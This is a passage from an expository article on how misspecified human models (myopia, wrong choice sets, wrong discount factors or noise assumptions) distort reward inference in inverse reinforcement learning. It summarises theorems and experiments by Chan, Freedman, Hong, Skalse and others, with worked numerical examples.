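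An example with invented numbers shows how watching the myopic driver can be worse than not watching her. Suppose she is equally likely to care about speed or not. Leaving the road gains speed at first but loses more later, when she has to slow down to rejoin. Over the whole drive, merging is therefore better by 2 if she cares about speed and by 1 if she doesn't. In fact she does care about speed, but she looks only a few steps ahead, so she leaves the road.

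An observer with the correct model learns the driver's preference from one drive. An observer that assumes a far-sighted driver with random errors and β = 1 expects her to leave the road 12% of the time if she cares about speed and 27% if she doesn't. After she leaves the road once, this observer lowers the probability that she cares about speed from 50% to 31%. After ten identical drives, the probability is about 0.03%. The observer grows more confident in the wrong answer with more data because it treats each drive as a separate random error, when all ten have the same cause.

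A rough model of the bias can remove much of this harm. In many of the tests, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness (planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily). But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the observer needs a precise model.

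This result is more favourable to modelling biases than the earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues, who attributed their small gains to their network's inaccurate planning. Chan and colleagues gave their observer an exact model of each bias, so their results show how much a perfect model could help but not how much a learned one will.

### Options the person never considered

A demonstrator model also includes an assumption about which options a person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

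The experiment used four gridworlds with lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set, while the robot assumed she had chosen from a different set. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the right set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Robot's set compared with the person's | Was the best path in the person's set? | Average loss |
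|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with losses of up to 24.7.

The opposite numbers in the first two rows illustrate a theorem. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If she has the first set and the robot assumes the second, the robot loses some amount, which may be negative. If the sets are swapped, it gains exactly that amount, so the average loss is zero when both cases are equally likely. The theorem doesn't cover people who fail to notice the best option, because they would choose differently from the two sets.

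The robot makes bad inferences when the person's choice is the worst option in the set it assumes she chose from. Suppose the shopper notices only a stale pack and an expensive one, and buys the expensive one. If the robot assumes she chose between the expensive pack and two cheaper, larger ones, it will infer that she prefers to pay more for a smaller pack. In one gridworld example, a simulated person took the better of two long paths through lava, and the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long paths.

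Freedman and colleagues recommend that designers err towards overestimating the person's options, since that makes the worst case less likely. However, most of the option sets they tested were random. In a fifth gridworld, they gave the person a more realistic blind spot by having her consider only paths that end at the goal. The robot still lost 0.666 there, even though it assumed a larger set.

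### A tiny mismatch can cause a large error

The models in these tests were clearly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even nearly correct models don't always give nearly correct rewards.

They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model predicts, averaged over the person's choices. It is zero when the two probabilities always agree. If someone takes one of two actions 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. The observer picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model.

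The theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model, recorded data and mismatch ε, however small, some demonstrator differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward function, but has a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards.

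The proof constructs this demonstrator around the data. For example, the record might contain five steering angles, one of them 12.345 degrees. The driver's reward function is chosen to be far from the one the observer will infer. She behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that she strongly prefers those five angles, each within an extremely narrow range. She rarely steers within such narrow ranges, so the overall mismatch between her behaviour and the model is tiny. But the recorded angles are her most likely ones, so the true reward explains the data perfectly. The observer's model does not include her preference for those angles, so the observer infers another reward.

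Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since her quirk has to match the data exactly. The data are also unusual, because if the observer recorded her for longer, most new angles would fall outside the narrow ranges and the model would describe them well.

### When the error stays in proportion

They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra assumption. If θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, the average squared error satisfies

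‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

This divergence is an average over the states the person visits, computed with her true reward. Halving it halves the upper bound on the squared error.

The assumption is that the person's policy and the model's are both strongly log-concave in θ. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with curvature of at least c. Each action is then most likely at one value of θ, and becomes steadily less likely as θ moves away from that value.

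With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The inferred θ̃ maximizes the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. Because of the curvature, this average is higher at θ̃ than at θ* by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. No model can have a higher average than the person's true choice probabilities, which exceed the assumed model's average at θ* by exactly the KL divergence. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the divergence. In this version, only the assumed model has to be log-concave.

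The bound is weaker for more reliable demonstrators. Suppose the man with three routes has a reward of θ times the amount of river on his route, which is 3, 2 or 0. For a single Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the curvature equals the variance of the amount of river across his possible routes. If θ is between 0 and 1, the curvature is at least 0.44, and a divergence of 0.02 limits the error in θ to about 0.30. If θ can be as high as 3, he may take the left route so consistently that the curvature can be as low as 0.046, and the limit rises to about 0.93.

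Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. If an observer sees someone go up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the model could shift the observer's estimate from one range to the other.

They also worked out upper limits on the mismatch caused by particular biases. When a person misjudges the transition probabilities or uses the wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the size of the error. These limits are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula allows a divergence of 8.9, while predicting uniformly random choices for someone who always takes the same action gives only 1.4.

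### Tests in gridworlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases cause large or small errors in the inferred reward when the observer doesn't account for them. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous path past lava to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, small mismatches between the observer's model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred value.

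The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the landing pad's position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of their sideways thrust or had not finished learning to play.

For the test with human data, the researchers trained a single policy to imitate the combined play of ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Under a model that assumes near-optimal play, these crashes would be evidence that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. The researchers then mixed the human policy into the observer's model in increasing amounts, and the error in the inferred pad position fell as the model improved.

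This is some of the only evidence from human behaviour on how misspecification affects an inferred reward, and it shows no sign of sudden failure. But the reward had only one unknown number, and the better models were made by mixing in the correct one. A researcher who improves a model by guessing at people's biases may not approach the correct model so directly.

### Which wrong models are harmless

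In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and the later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask which mismatches between the model and the demonstrator, large or small, never lead to a harmful mistake. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

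The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other, however she distributes her errors. This is because the model always infers that her most frequent action is the best one. The man with the swapped routes fails this condition because his most frequent route is his worst.

The stricter standard allows few errors other than a wrong β, which changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Suppose a man values the left route at 3, the middle at 2 and the right at 0, but takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The Boltzmann model correctly infers that left is best, but wrongly infers that right is better than middle. If the left route closes, a system that relies on this ranking will go right and earn 0 instead of 2.

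Skalse and Abate also found that the usual models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Shaping helps to explain why. The woman in the earlier example gets 1 for each minute in the library and plans with γ = 0.9. A shaping term with Φ equal to 1,000 in the library gives her another 900 for stepping in, −100 for each minute she stays and −1,000 for stepping out. These amounts cancel at γ = 0.9, so she walks to the library exactly as before. If she planned with γ = 0.91, the shaping term would add 900 − 100 × 0.91/0.09, or about −111, for stepping in and staying. That outweighs the 10 that the library is otherwise worth, so her best policy would be to stay out. An observer that assumes γ = 0.91 sees the same walk with or without the shaping term, so it must be wrong about her reward in one of the two cases.

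With a larger Φ, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the size of the rewards and assuming that only one reward function fits the data.

In 2025 Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to people who do not discount exponentially, including hyperbolic discounters. They found that such a person's behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer models the discounting correctly. For example, suppose a woman can have a reward of 6 now or 10 a minute later, and she halves the value of anything a minute away. She values the immediate reward more by 6 − 5 = 1. If the rewards were 1.5 now or 1 a minute later, the margin would also be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so she would take the immediate reward equally often. Without discounting, waiting is better in the first case but not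 in the second. Other choices could distinguish the two cases, if the observer saw them.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent guarantees separate the error that more data can reduce from the error that it can't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the first kind. Its method estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action and then solves for the reward, and the bound adds the errors from these two steps. Even if the data cover every situation evenly, an error in the estimated log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The bound is also weaker when some actions are very rare.

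These errors shrink with more data, but the bound does not measure the harm from a wrong demonstrator model, which more data would not remove.

Villin and colleagues, who choose the environments in which a person demonstrates a task, do include a term for a wrong model. In simplified form, their bound is

loss in an environment ≤ error from limited data + demonstrator's own loss.

The last term is how far the person falls short of the best policy for her true reward, in whichever of the available environments she does worst. More demonstrations don't reduce it. If the only mistake is a wrong β, the upper bound on this term grows with the square of the relative error, so the bound for a 20% error is four times the bound for a 10% error. A wrong β matters here because Villin and colleagues count randomness as part of what the person values, but it would make no difference to a system that simply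 takes the best action.

The bound holds only if a single reward function, close to the true one, explains her behaviour in all the environments. This condition fits someone who slightly misjudges what matters in a task. It doesn't fit the man with the swapped routes, because the reward function that explains his walks is nearly the reverse of his own. Even where the bound applies, it guarantees only that the system will do about as well as the person, not that it will avoid her mistakes.

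### Why the findings differ

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Chan and colleagues measured the probability given to the true reward function, Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward parameters, and Freedman and colleagues measured the reward that the robot earned. An observer that infers route rewards of 30, 20 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0 has made a large error in the parameters but will still choose the best route. In the invented driving example, the observer becomes almost certain that the driver doesn't care about speed, and its log loss of 8.1 is far worse than the prior's 0.7. Yet a system that acted on this belief would merge, which is the best action for the driver.

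The results also differ in which cases they cover. Hong and colleagues' negative theorem allows an adversary to design the demonstrator after seeing the data, while their positive one averages over the data that a demonstrator would produce. Skalse and Abate count a model as unsafe if it fails for even one reward function, however strange. Freedman and colleagues proved an average of zero, but that average includes individual cases with losses. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are more pessimistic than any of these because they cover every possible planner, not just those close to the assumed one.

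The harm from a wrong model also depends on the environment in which the system will use the reward. On an empty motorway, the observer's false belief about the driver would make the system drive too slowly for her, although the same belief did no harm when merging. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward's parameters partly because some environment can always magnify a small error. A system that will only take over the same commute needs a much less accurate reward than one that has to plan trips in another city.

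The proportional bound also allows very large errors when the mismatch is large. For the man with the swapped routes, the divergence between his choices and the noise-only model's predictions for someone who likes the market is about 2.0. That is roughly 100 times the divergence for a model that predicts 60% instead of 70%, so the bound allows a squared error about 100 times as large.
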